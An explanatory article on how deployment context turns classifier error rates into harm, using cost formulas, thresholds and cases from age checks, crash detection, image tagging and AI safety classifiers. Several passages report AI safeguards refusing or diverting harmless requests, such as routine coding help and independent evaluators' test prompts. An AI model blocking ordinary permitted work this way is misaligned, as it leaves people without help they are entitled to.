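# How deployment context determines the harms of classifier errors

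## What is a classifier error, and what counts as a harm?

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a set of categories. Email services use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, and hospitals use them to identify patients whose condition may be getting worse. Every classifier makes mistakes, and the same mistake can briefly irritate one person and cause another to lose a job. How much harm a mistake does depends partly on the model and partly on its deployment context, meaning where, on whom and for what purpose people use the classifier, and what they and other systems do with its output.

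The terms for harm are newer and less precise than the settled statistical terms for counting errors, and people often quote an error rate as if it measured harm.

### From a photo to an action

A hypothetical phone app sorts its owner's pictures into albums, one of them for dogs. When the owner photographs her sofa, the app passes the pixels to a model. The model returns a score between 0 and 1 for every category in its label set, the list of possible categories. The picture gets a score of 0.83 for "dog" because of a brown cushion on the sofa.

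The app's makers have set a threshold, say 0.80, and the app attaches the label to any picture whose score reaches it. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule as a decision of 1 if s(x) ≥ τ and 0 if s(x) < τ, where x is the input, s(x) its score and τ the threshold. The app then acts on the label, here by filing a picture of a cushion among the dogs.

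People chose both the threshold and the action in that chain, and they could have chosen differently. A threshold of 0.90 would keep the cushion out of the album, but it would also keep out some real dogs seen from behind. As for the action, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, contrast image tags, which mostly go to human readers (for example, in photo search or descriptions for blind users), with the output of object recognition, which often triggers an automatic action, such as a car steering around an obstacle.

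### Counting the errors

Suppose someone checks 10,000 of the app's pictures by hand and gets these made-up counts.

| | App labels it "dog" | App does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in the picture | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| No dog in the picture | 190 | 9,310 | 9,500 |
| Total | 640 | 9,360 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of inputs that contain what the classifier is meant to detect, 500 out of 10,000, or 5%. The false positive rate is the share of pictures without a dog that the app wrongly labels, 190 out of 9,500, or 2%. The false negative rate is the share of dog pictures that it misses, 50 out of 500, or 10%. Researchers often report recall instead, which is the share of dog pictures that it catches, 90%. Precision is the share of labelled pictures that really show a dog, 450 out of 640, or about 70%.

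The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both are calculated using the same 190 mistakes. Those mistakes are 2% of the photos without dogs but 30% of the dog album. Accuracy, the share of all 10,000 decisions that are right, is 97.6%, only 2.6 percentage points above the 95% an app would score if it never used the label.

To compare groups of people, an evaluator draws up a table like this for each group. One common test requires equal error rates, meaning that the false positive rate is the same in every group and so is the false negative rate. Any difference is an error-rate gap. Another common test requires equal precision, meaning that a flag is equally likely to be correct in every group. A classifier can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose a second group of users photographs dogs more often, so its base rate is 20%, while both error rates stay the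 same. In 10,000 of this group's pictures, the app labels 1,800 dogs correctly and 160 other pictures wrongly, so its precision is about 92%, compared with 70% for the first group.

### Errors, harms and the difference

A classifier error is a wrong output, and it causes harm only if it leaves someone worse off. If a photo app puts a picture of a cushion in an album of dogs, that is an error, but it harms nobody if the owner never opens the album, or opens it and laughs.

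Calling an output wrong also assumes there is a right answer, and some label sets don't contain one. Katzman and colleagues observe that a binary gender classifier relies on the beliefs that gender shows in a person's appearance and that there are only two genders. Both labels are wrong for someone who is neither a man nor a woman, and the developer can't fix that by changing the classifier's threshold.

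*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) reviews 172 articles and frameworks and groups the harms into five categories. Three bear most directly on classifiers: representational, allocative and quality-of-service harms. The other two cover damage to relations between people and damage to society at large. Physical injury has no category of its own and needs to be added. *List of Harms*, an online catalogue adapted from a Microsoft framework, illustrates physical injury with a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian because the software did not recognise a person crossing away from the sidewalk.

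Allocative harm is the loss of an opportunity or a resource. The catalogue's example is a résumé screener that consistently ranks men above women. Loss of liberty is also allocative, since classifier scores can inform decisions about preventive custody, one of the uses that Flores and colleagues mention. Quality-of-service harm means that a product works worse for some groups than for others, which Shelby and colleagues find especially likely when the input is a face or a voice. Someone whose dictation software keeps mishearing her does extra work for a poorer result, even though she has not lost a job or been injured.

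Representational harm comes from depicting a person or group in a demeaning or stereotyped way. The best-known case is the tag "gorillas", which Google Photos applied to a picture of Black people. Katzman and colleagues point out that the tag and the picture were a problem only in combination. They hold that such harms damage the standing of a whole group and affect all its members. This stretches the idea of harm as a setback to someone, because the people in the picture may never see the tag. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) divides representational harm into stereotyping, demeaning and erasing.

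A classifier can also cause harm when all its outputs are correct. Some tagging systems tend to give men's pictures tags about professions and women's pictures tags about looks. Even if each tag is correct, the pattern portrays the two groups differently. A face recognition system that monitors civilians takes away their anonymity, and more so as it becomes more accurate.

In medicine, accurate predictions can lead to harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) examines models that predict how patients will fare and that doctors use to decide on treatment. If a group with a poor forecast loses a treatment that was helping, its outcomes get worse and the forecast comes true. In the paper's numerical experiments, the AUC, a measure of how well scores rank positive cases above negative ones, could rise by more than 0.1 after such a change. A hospital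 that monitored only the AUC would conclude that its model had improved. Forecasters recognise the general problem. *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024), an interview study, classifies the harms of forecasting by the forecaster's intention and the forecast's accuracy, which allows for well-meant, accurate forecasts that hurt people.

### The parts of a deployment context

If some errors cause no harm and some harms occur without an error, an evaluator has to examine more than the model. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) express this as B = f(M, S, C). Deployed behaviour B depends on the model M, the scaffolding S around it (prompts, tools, interface) and the context C, which includes the users, the task and the oversight. Tests of M alone cannot determine B unless S and C stay fixed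 or make no difference. They write about language models, but the point also applies to a dog classifier.

Suppose a letting agency licenses the photo app's model, keeps the threshold at 0.80 and runs it on inspection photographs of flats whose leases forbid pets. When the model labels a picture "dog", the agency's software sends the tenant a penalty notice. The model is identical to the one in the photo app, but six parts of the context are different.

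| Part of the context | Photo app | Letting agency |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Snapshots, many framed around a pet | An inspector's hurried pictures of dim rooms |
| Exposure | Every picture the owner takes | Monthly in some buildings, yearly in others |
| Base rate | 5% of pictures show a dog | Very few do, since most tenants keep to the lease |
| Action taken | The picture joins an album | The tenant receives a penalty notice |
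| Reversibility | One tap removes the picture | The tenant must find someone to appeal to, perhaps after paying |
| Who bears the cost | The owner, who chose the app and enjoys it | The tenant, who did neither |

Exposure means how often a person or group goes through the classifier. A tenant in a building with monthly inspections runs the risk of a false accusation twelve times as often as a tenant inspected once a year, but error rates don't show this difference because they are averaged over pictures. The new inputs may change the error rates, and the lower base rate will reduce precision even if they don't. A table of counts also doesn't record the action taken, whether it can be reversed, or who bears the consequences. Engineers look for such things before launch through hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system can lead to harm.

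### What researchers have measured

Published research has mostly measured how models perform on test data. In the standard account of this practice, *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues at Google (2022) sampled and read 200 papers from leading conferences. Half were on language, published from 2017 to 2021, and half were on computer vision, published from 2019 to 2021. A quarter of the vision papers came from the medical imaging conference MICCAI. Of the 195 papers that evaluated a model, 175 used test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data and only 53 used data from anywhere else, with some using both. Accuracy and closely related metrics were the most common, appearing in 76 papers. Thirty-one papers reported statistical significance and 26 gave error bars. Breakdowns by subgroup were rare, and the team found no fairness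 analyses.

Hutchinson and colleagues explain the pattern by separating two purposes. A learner-centric evaluation asks whether one learning algorithm is better than another. An application-centric evaluation asks what will happen when a particular model enters a particular setting of people and machines. Accuracy on familiar data is a sensible answer to the learner-centric question, and that is the question most of these papers were asking. The danger lies in borrowing the method to approve a product. To get from "what will this model do in its setting?" to "what is its accuracy on the test set?", an evaluator has to make six assumptions:

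1. Only consequences matter, so it is irrelevant how the makers obtained the data or treated the people who labelled it.
2. The setting boils down to inputs and correct answers, with no feedback loops and no human reviewers.
3. Once the model has made its prediction, the input no longer matters. Missing a pedestrian on the sidewalk is then no different from missing one who is crossing the road.
4. A single number can express the effects on a person, and it makes sense to average those numbers across people.
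5. All failures are equivalent.
6. The test data resemble what will arrive in use.

The fifth assumption, that all errors are equally bad, does the most to obscure harm. It gives a prediction a value of 1 if it matches the truth and 0 if it doesn't, whatever the mismatch. Labelling a person as an animal then counts the same as an inoffensive mistake, and sending a penalty notice to an innocent tenant counts the same as failing to detect a terrier. Hutchinson and colleagues recommend reporting false positives and false negatives separately when their harms can't be compared, and weighting them when they can.

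Their survey includes no papers after 2021, its sample was small, and published papers reveal little about what companies test in private. Later, broader surveys found much the same habits. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) also examined MICCAI papers, this time from the 2023 conference. Accuracy was the most common metric in the classification papers, at 72%, and only 13% of those papers tested for significance, although more than 80% claimed to beat earlier methods. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, which repeats the fifth assumption by treating an answer as either a match or not. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Vishwarupe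 and colleagues audited 16 benchmarks and found that none scored whether a model's output helps a user check it.

Evidence from actual use is also thin. *Incentives Of EdTech* (2026) reviewed papers on language technology for education and found that 79.4% present systems that never reached real users, while 9.8% report a genuine deployment. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from large AI companies and leading American universities. Only 4% of the corporate papers and 6% of the academic ones dealt with high-stakes deployment areas such as medicine, finance or misinformation.

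Outside evaluators fill part of the gap. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) graded reports on bias, privacy and other social impacts for detail, on a scale from 0 to 3. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, while third parties' reports averaged 2.64. Developers' reporting on bias had also declined over time, and one company interviewee said of bias that "it's not a priority right now". The grades measure how much a report discloses, so a high grade doesn't guarantee that the underlying test was sound.

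The largest of these surveys, by Flores and colleagues, also addresses the fifth assumption most directly. They had a language model read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, with human spot checks. Among papers with binary classifiers, accuracy appeared in 55.8% at ICML, a general machine learning conference, 61.3% at FAccT, which focuses on fairness and accountability, and 33.6% at CHIL, a health conference where AUC was the most common metric. They also explain that accuracy equals one minus twice the average loss per decision, provided that every false positive and every false negative counts as a loss of exactly one half. The photo app's 240 mistakes, at one half each, give an average loss of 0.012 per picture, and one minus twice that is its accuracy of 97.6%. In criminal sentencing, the same weighting treats a wrongful imprisonment as no worse than a wrongful release. Replacing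 the two halves with realistic losses is the first step towards a formula for expected harm.

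## Why does the same error rate do more harm in one product than in another?

To build realistic losses into the calculation, start with N inputs, of which a share π (the base rate) are true cases. The classifier misses a fraction of those true cases equal to its false negative rate, FNR. If each miss costs c_FN, the misses together cost N × π × FNR × c_FN. The remaining N × (1 − π) inputs are true negatives. A fraction of them equal to the false positive rate, FPR, set off false alarms, and each false alarm costs c_FP. Adding the two gives the formula:

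expected harm = N × [π × FNR × c_FN + (1 − π) × FPR × c_FP]

For the photo app, with both costs at one half, the bracket is 0.05 × 0.10 × ½ + 0.95 × 0.02 × ½ = 0.012, the same average loss per picture as before. FNR and FPR describe the classifier, while the other four quantities come from the product. Test reports usually leave those four out.

The costs can be measured in units other than money, such as wasted time or the severity of an illness (Elkan, 2001, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*). Whatever the unit, all the costs must be measured from one fixed baseline, and Elkan shows how easily people get this wrong. The cost table that came with a well-known set of German credit data puts the cost of refusing a loan at 1 for a good customer and 0 for a bad one. But the bank's cash position is the same after either refusal, so the table wrongly counts a lost profit as a payment.

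The formula above sets the harm of a correct decision at zero, so c_FN is the difference in harm between missing a case and catching it. If nobody acts on the flags, missing a case does no more harm than catching it, and c_FN is zero. The response to a flag therefore determines the harm of a miss as well as that of a false alarm.

### One classifier in two places

A clinic and an airport use classifiers that each catch 90% of true cases and have a false positive rate of 1%. The clinic screens 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 are ill. The airport screens 1,000,000 bags, of which 100 contain a weapon.

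| | Clinic | Airport |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| True cases | 1,000 | 100 |
| Caught | 900 | 90 |
| Missed | 100 | 10 |
| False alarms | 90 | 9,999 |
| Correct flags out of all flags | 900 of 990 (91%) | 90 of 10,089 (0.9%) |

Suppose that in both places a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 100. The clinic's total harm with the classifier is 100 × 100 + 90 = 10,090. Without it, the clinic would have missed all 1,000 patients, for a total of 100,000. The airport's total is 10 × 100 + 9,999 = 10,999 with the classifier and would have been 10,000 without it. The classifier removes about nine-tenths of the harm in the clinic but slightly increases it at the airport. The airport would benefit only if a miss were more than 111 times as bad as a false alarm, because the classifier raises 111 false alarms for every weapon it finds.

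The harm from a false alarm depends on what the staff do next. If a guard spends two minutes searching each flagged bag, the false alarms take up about 333 hours of work, which many people would think worthwhile for finding 90 weapons. If the airport evacuated the terminal at every flag, the same 1% false positive rate would cause 9,999 needless evacuations. At the clinic, giving the 90 healthy patients a second blood test would do little harm, but sending them straight to surgery would do serious harm. Readers can't tell from a false positive rate alone which of these responses follows a flag, or whether police treat a face match as a lead or as grounds for arrest.

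### Where the threshold should go

An operator can trade one kind of error for the other by moving the threshold. Consider a single input that has a probability p of being a true case. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × c_FN, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP. Flagging is cheaper when the second amount is smaller than the first, which rearranges to:

flag when p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

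Elkan derives a more general form of the rule, in which correct decisions can also do harm. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, which standard learning algorithms use implicitly. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 0.1. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 1/101, or about 0.99%. Acting on the airport flags did more harm than good because a flagged bag has only a 0.89% chance of containing a weapon, which is below that threshold.

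Elkan's example of card fraud shows that the right threshold can change from one input to the next. The bank loses $20 when it annoys an honest customer by refusing a payment, and gains $20 when it refuses a fraudster. If it approves a payment, it loses the whole amount if the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% if it is honest. So the bank should refuse a $50 payment when the chance of fraud is above 23%, and a $1,000 payment when it is above about 4%. This policy could be right even if most of the large payments it refuses are honest.

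The rule needs a real probability, and many classifiers' scores are not. Even a score that was a good probability during training becomes inaccurate if the base rate changes. Elkan proves a correction for this, assuming that positive cases still look the same as before and negative cases do too. Suppose developers train a model on data in which half the cases are positive, and the model gives an input a 0.9 probability of being positive. In a population where only 1% of cases are positive, the same input has a probability of about 0.08. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would flag the input before the correction but not after.

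### Age checks and the way back in

Age checks are a large-scale application of these quantities. Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. Platforms can check age by estimating it from a selfie. Before the law took effect, testers in a government-funded trial measured how often such software let people of different ages through a 16+ gate. The table gives results for six providers, taken from the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025).

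| True age | Wrongly admitted | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 38% | – |
| 14 | 59% | – |
| 15 | 73% | – |
| 16 | – | 14% |
| 17 | – | 9% |
| 18 | – | 2% |

The testers call a wrongly admitted child a false positive, because a "positive" is someone old enough to enter. If the aim is to detect children, the same error is a false negative. The actual error rates are probably worse than the table shows, since the testers left out two providers that did consistently badly at this gate. The report's text also gives wrongful refusal rates of 8.5% for 16-year-olds and 2.6% for 17-year-olds, well below the figures in its own results table.

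Errors cluster around the age cut-off, so the most important base rate is the share of users who are 14 to 17. The same software could rarely make errors on a fishing platform for retired people.

The trial's remedy is a buffer, in which the platform admits people whose estimated age is well above 16, refuses those well below it, and sends everyone in between to a second check, such as an identity document. To stop nearly all wrongful admissions, the buffer would have to extend to around 19 or 20, which would put a great many 16- to 18-year-olds through the second check. How much harm that does depends on how hard the second check is to complete. The Age Check Certification Scheme notes that young people are less likely to hold official documents. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Australian guidance bars platforms from making government ID the only method and requires them to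 offer a review to anyone they wrongly flag as under 16.

Errors also harm the platforms, but in different ways from how they harm children. Another law firm's summary, Corrs' *Under 16 social media ban eSafety Commissioner's regulatory guidelines*, explains that each platform sets its own acceptable error threshold according to its risks and users, with no minimum accuracy. Courts can impose penalties of up to A$49.5 million, and in June 2026 the government announced a plan to double the maximum, according to Telecompaper's *Australia proposes stronger enforcement and higher penalties for under-16 social media ban*. But the regulator, eSafety, has to prove that a platform failed to take reasonable steps, and finding some children on the platform is not enough. One more missed 15-year-old therefore does a platform almost no harm until there are enough misses to support a case against it,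 whereas the platform loses a user immediately when it refuses a 16-year-old.

The early results are consistent with those incentives, though they don't prove that the incentives were the cause. In *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), its March compliance update, the regulator eSafety reported that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December, and that wrongful blocking of people aged 16 or over did not appear widespread. Wrongful admission of under-16s did appear widespread. At least one platform invited users who had declared an age under 16 to take an age check in case they had entered their age wrongly. Platforms that offered facial estimation for this check were sending 14- and 15-year-olds to the test most likely to misclassify them.

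Some platforms also allowed ten or more attempts at the same check, although good practice is no more than five. On the trial's figures, a 13-year-old has a 38% chance of passing on any one attempt. If attempts were independent, five of them would raise that to 91%. Attempts with the same face aren't independent, so the real figure is probably lower. But the miss rate of the whole feature can still be far higher than that of the classifier alone.

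Many children were never assessed by a classifier. In eSafety's survey of 898 parents in January and February 2026, 66.8% of those whose child still had an account said one reason was that the platform had not yet asked for proof of age. Stanciuc (2026) reported in July, in *Australia's under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check*, that testers who had helped design the country's age-check regime opened 50 accounts with a declared age of 16, and nine of the ten platforms never asked for proof. A more accurate age estimator would have made no difference to those sign-ups.

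ChatGPT limits the harm of the opposite mistake, mistaking an adult for a minor. OpenAI announced age prediction for the chatbot in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system infers whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the topics of conversation, the time of day and the age of the account. A misjudged adult keeps the account but moves to a version for teenagers, which limits content such as graphic violence and sexual roleplay. That version also has no advertisements, which a few adults may prefer. The adult can leave it by sending a live selfie or a government ID, depending on the country, to an outside company called Persona.

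That is a much smaller loss than being locked out, but the remedy has drawbacks too. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who minded the extra click less than being misread by a chatbot and having to hand over more personal details. OpenAI's help page gives no error rate, but ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in January 2026, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. If the system misjudged adults amounting to 1% of those users, it would affect 8 million people, so even a small harm from each mistake would add up.

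### Making a false alarm cheaper

Anthropic used a different kind of fallback when it released the language model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Classifiers screen requests for dangerous uses in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that a flagged request either gets no answer or goes to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, depending on the user's preference. Anthropic said that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback.

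Under the threshold rule, when a miss is far worse than a false alarm, halving the harm of a false alarm roughly halves the threshold, because c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN) is almost the same as c_FP / c_FN. The company can therefore justify flagging more questions if a harmless question about proteins still gets a decent answer from the second-best model. Anthropic later wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it had expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

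The 95% is not an error rate, however, because it doesn't measure how many of the remaining sessions were harmless or how many dangerous requests got through. It is also an average over all users. Someone who asks about recipes is unlikely to see a fallback, while a working biologist may see one every day. Changing the classifier can shift the burden to other users. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic acknowledged that a new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

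For people who compare models, an answer from a weaker fallback model can be worse than no answer, because they need to know which model they are testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the system refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

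### When somebody else pays

The people harmed by a false alarm may have no connection with the product. In September 2022 Apple introduced crash detection on the iPhone 14 and its new watches, which call the emergency services when they detect a jolt like that of a severe car crash. Skiers fall often, and a fall can produce a similar jolt, so the device can call for help when there has been no car crash.

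The 911 centre in Summit County, in Colorado's ski country, received 111 automatic crash notifications in November 2022, 338 in December and 524 in January, according to its interim director, Trina Dummer, in the Denver Gazette's *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams*. Most of these notifications, but not necessarily all, were false. KUNC's *Colorado ski town emergency dispatch centers fielding dozens of automated 911 calls* (2023) reports 15 to 20 automated calls a day from four ski areas in nearby Pitkin County. In Cook County, Minnesota, the sheriff had counted 155 false calls since 1 December, according to Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls*.

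Roller coasters also set off the feature. A dispatch centre in Warren County, Ohio, received 12 calls in three weeks from the phones of people riding at one amusement park, according to the University of Cincinnati's *WCPO* (2022), a summary of a local television report.

A false call does the skier almost no harm. Many skiers never notice it, and often nobody answers when the dispatcher rings back. But the call takes up the dispatcher's time and may delay help for someone with a real emergency. Dummer told KUNC that her centre was "absolutely diverting essential resources away from people who need it". If Apple considered only its customers when setting the threshold, it would weigh a possible death against a moment's embarrassment and choose a very sensitive detector. Including the dispatchers' time in c_FP raises the best threshold.

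An Apple spokesperson said that the feature had already helped save several lives and that Apple had updated its software in late 2022 to reduce false calls (MacRumors, *Apple responds to false crash detection report*, 2023). Summit County's count kept rising afterwards, but the ski season was also getting busier, so the monthly totals can't show whether the updates worked.

Dispatchers can reduce the burden of false calls themselves. In Grand County, Colorado, they often screen the calls and don't ring back unless something else suggests trouble, the sheriff told The Colorado Sun. That saves time, but it could also lead them to dismiss a skier who really has hit a tree. The formula simply adds up the harm from each error, which may not work here because a false call that is only a nuisance on a quiet morning could delay an ambulance when every dispatcher is busy.

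### Weighting a benchmark by what people ask

Tests of language models have the same gap between error rates and harm. A safety benchmark typically sends a model a fixed set of dangerous requests and reports the share that it refuses. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 such benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail proportions. They propose multiplying the failure rate by how common each kind of request is in real use:

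calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × real-world prevalence

They tried this on Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, using prevalence figures from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity, so its failure rate was a little over twice as high for hate or toxicity. Hateful requests were also nearly three times as common in WildChat, so the estimated frequency of failures is about six times as high, at 7 in 100,000 queries compared with roughly 1 in 100,000. Their results for violence and sexual content need more care, because the printed figures multiply correctly only if the two prevalences are swapped.

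In terms of the expected-harm formula, the calibrated frequency is the base rate times the false negative rate. It leaves out how much harm a miss does, so the method could rank a rare catastrophe last. It also leaves out the second half of the formula, which here means harmless requests that the model refuses, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

Yu and colleagues also account for severity in two further examples. The first estimates a platform's yearly liability for copyright infringement. They start from a 0.6% failure rate on a benchmark, and assume that about 1% of queries are relevant attempts to get round the model's safeguards and that about 0.2% of infringements lead to legal action. With 3.6 million queries a year and average damages of $31,591, the estimated liability is roughly $14,000 a year. They present this only as an order of magnitude, which is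 sensible because the calculation multiplies five uncertain numbers.

Their second example is about American teenagers who ask chatbots for help with their mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts, two models, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5, each gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for gpt-5.6-sol, mainly because the researchers estimated that its platform had 59% of these conversations, compared with 3% for claude-sonnet-5's. That difference should matter to a regulator deciding where to look first, but not to a parent choosing between the two models, because it doesn't measure the risk in any one conversation. The researchers stress that they estimated exposure and did not observe any clinical harm.

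The prevalence figure used in the multiplication is also hard to measure. People ask different things of a homework helper and a companion app, so a figure from one collection of chats may not suit another product. The method also works only if a model fails on real requests as often as on test prompts in the same category. Yu and colleagues suggest treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on the risk in deployment and adding a safety margin, as engineers do for bridges.

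### Can every harm have a price?

Many people will object that some of these harms can't sensibly be given a number. Nobody knows how many bag searches equal one death, and it may seem wrong in itself to put a wrongful accusation and a missed crime on one scale. Part of the difficulty is practical, because only 36 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those include a principled reason for their levels.

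The usual reply is that anyone who sets a threshold has already judged how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. Elkan shows that the decision depends only on this ratio, so no one has to value a life or a reputation in dollars. A threshold t implies that a false alarm is t / (1 − t) times as bad as a miss. If the photo app's scores are real probabilities, its threshold of 0.80 implies that a cushion in the dog album is four times as bad as a missing dog, which seems harmless enough. When the letting agency keeps the same threshold, it treats a penalty notice to an innocent tenant as only four times as bad as overlooking a pet, though probably nobody at the agency ever thought so.

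This reply shows that operators who have chosen a threshold have made a trade, but not that the trade was fair or theirs to make. It is also consistent to believe that no number of detected pets could justify one false accusation. That position corresponds to a threshold of 1, which in practice means not using the classifier for penalties. Giving a harm the same weight for everyone can also hide disagreement about how bad it is, as well as differences between groups in who suffers it. Yu and colleagues point out that demographic groups sometimes rate the harm in identical scenarios differently, and they regard such disagreement as information that evaluators should keep.

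An exact measure of harm is often unnecessary. The airport only has to decide whether missing one weapon is worse than searching 111 innocent bags, and most people could decide that without a formula.

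## Do all wrong labels hurt equally?

A yes-or-no classifier can be wrong in only two ways, so two estimates of harm cover all its errors. A photo app with 80 labels can mistake any category for any of the other 79, which makes 6,320 possible confusions, and accuracy gives them all the same weight.

A cost matrix gives each confusion its own weight. It has a row for every true category i and a column for every label j, and the cell C(i, j) holds the harm of putting label j on a picture of i. The expected harm from N pictures is then:

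expected harm = N × Σᵢ πᵢ Σⱼ P(j | i) × C(i, j)

Here πᵢ is the share of pictures that really show i, and P(j | i) is how often the classifier labels such a picture j. If every wrong label is weighted 1 and every right one 0, the formula gives the error rate.

### An accurate model that does more harm

Suppose two models label 1,000 pictures of 900 people, 90 dogs and 10 gorillas. All the numbers are invented.

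| Error | Harm of each | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person labelled "dog" | 5 | 6 | 12 |
| Person labelled "gorilla" | 500 | 4 | 0 |
| Dog given a wrong label | 1 | 6 | 18 |
| Gorilla given a wrong label | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Total errors | | 20 | 40 |
| Accuracy | | 98% | 96% |
| Total harm | | 2,040 | 88 |

Model A makes half as many errors as Model B but causes 23 times as much harm, nearly all of it by labelling people "gorilla" in four pictures. The weight of 500 given to each of those errors is arbitrary, but Model B causes less harm as long as labelling a person "gorilla" is more than 12 times as bad as mislabelling an animal. Model B avoids those errors crudely, by never using the label "gorilla", so it gets all ten gorillas wrong.

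A developer can also apply the matrix to one picture at a time. To extend Elkan's threshold rule to many labels, the developer calculates the expected cost of each label and chooses the one with the lowest. Suppose a model gives a picture a 68% chance of showing a gorilla, 30% a person and 2% a dog. An app built for accuracy would choose "gorilla". With the costs in the table, that label has an expected cost of about 150, against 2.2 for "dog" and 0.7 for "person", so the app should choose "person" or leave the picture untagged. "Gorilla" has the lowest expected cost only when the chance of a person falls below about 0.2%.

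### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

In 2015, Google's new Photos app grouped pictures of Jacky Alciné, a Brooklyn programmer of Haitian descent, and a Black friend under the heading "Gorillas", according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*. Google apologised, and its executive Yonatan Zunger described the error as "high on my list of bugs you 'never' want to see happen" (BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*). He also said that the app had labelled people of all races as dogs, ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015) reports.

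Katzman and colleagues explain that the gorilla label is so much worse because people have long dehumanised Black people by likening them to gorillas. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) traces the comparison back to the thirteenth century and finds it still current in depictions of Black footballers in Europe and caricatures of Barack Obama. The harm therefore depends on who is in the picture, which a matrix with a single row for "person" can't represent. Google doesn't appear to have published how often the app labelled people of each race as animals, but Black people would have been harmed more even if the rates had been equal.

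Google's remedy was to block the word "gorilla" in 2015, a spokesperson told Wired. It later blocked "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" too, according to DIYPhotography's *There, I fixed it*. When The New York Times searched 44 images in Google Photos in 2023, the app found the cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, according to PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023). Google said the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Apple Photos also failed to find most primates, and returned results for "gorilla" only when the word appeared in a picture, such as on a roll of Gorilla Tape.

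The block guarantees that nobody will find a relative filed under "Gorillas", but it also makes search fail for people who do have pictures of gorillas, as one iPhone owner noticed in *suggested searches in apple photos* (2019). Each of them loses little, since they can still scroll to the picture. But nearly half a billion people were using search in Google Photos every month by 2024 (Aspinall, 2024, *Improved search in Google Photos*). If one in 10,000 of them looked for an ape or a monkey, about 50,000 people would be disappointed each month. At the invented weights above, that is as much harm as labelling 100 people as gorillas. Many people would reject this trade-off whatever the weights, and they are probably right for a family album, though the same block would ruin an app for zookeepers.

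Blocking a word doesn't teach a model to tell people from animals. The Markup, an investigative news outlet, describes the block as patching over the problem, and later tests of other image-labelling products support this. Kayser-Bril's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* reports that an iPhone 8 filed pictures of dark-skinned characters under "Animal", and that Google Vision, a labelling service for developers, returned "Mammals" for the same kind of picture. For most of the cartoon characters his team tried, darkening the skin changed Google's label from human to animal. The team used only a handful of drawings, and a white colleague said that her phone had labelled her children "Animal" too, so the test can't be used to estimate an error rate. But it shows that a list of blocked words can miss a related word that is insulting in much the same way.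 OpenAI's labelling experiments with its image model CLIP also showed that the available labels affect which people a model misdescribes.

Google chose a milder remedy in another case. In 2020 Google Vision labelled a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer "gun", but labelled the same hand "tool" after testers lightened the skin. Kayser-Bril points out in *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* that few vision systems had been trained on many images of hand-held thermometers. Google now shows "gun" only when the model's confidence is high. This is close to the policy implied by the cost matrix, and it keeps the label available for pictures of guns. But a high threshold won't prevent errors about dark-skinned people that the model makes with high confidence.

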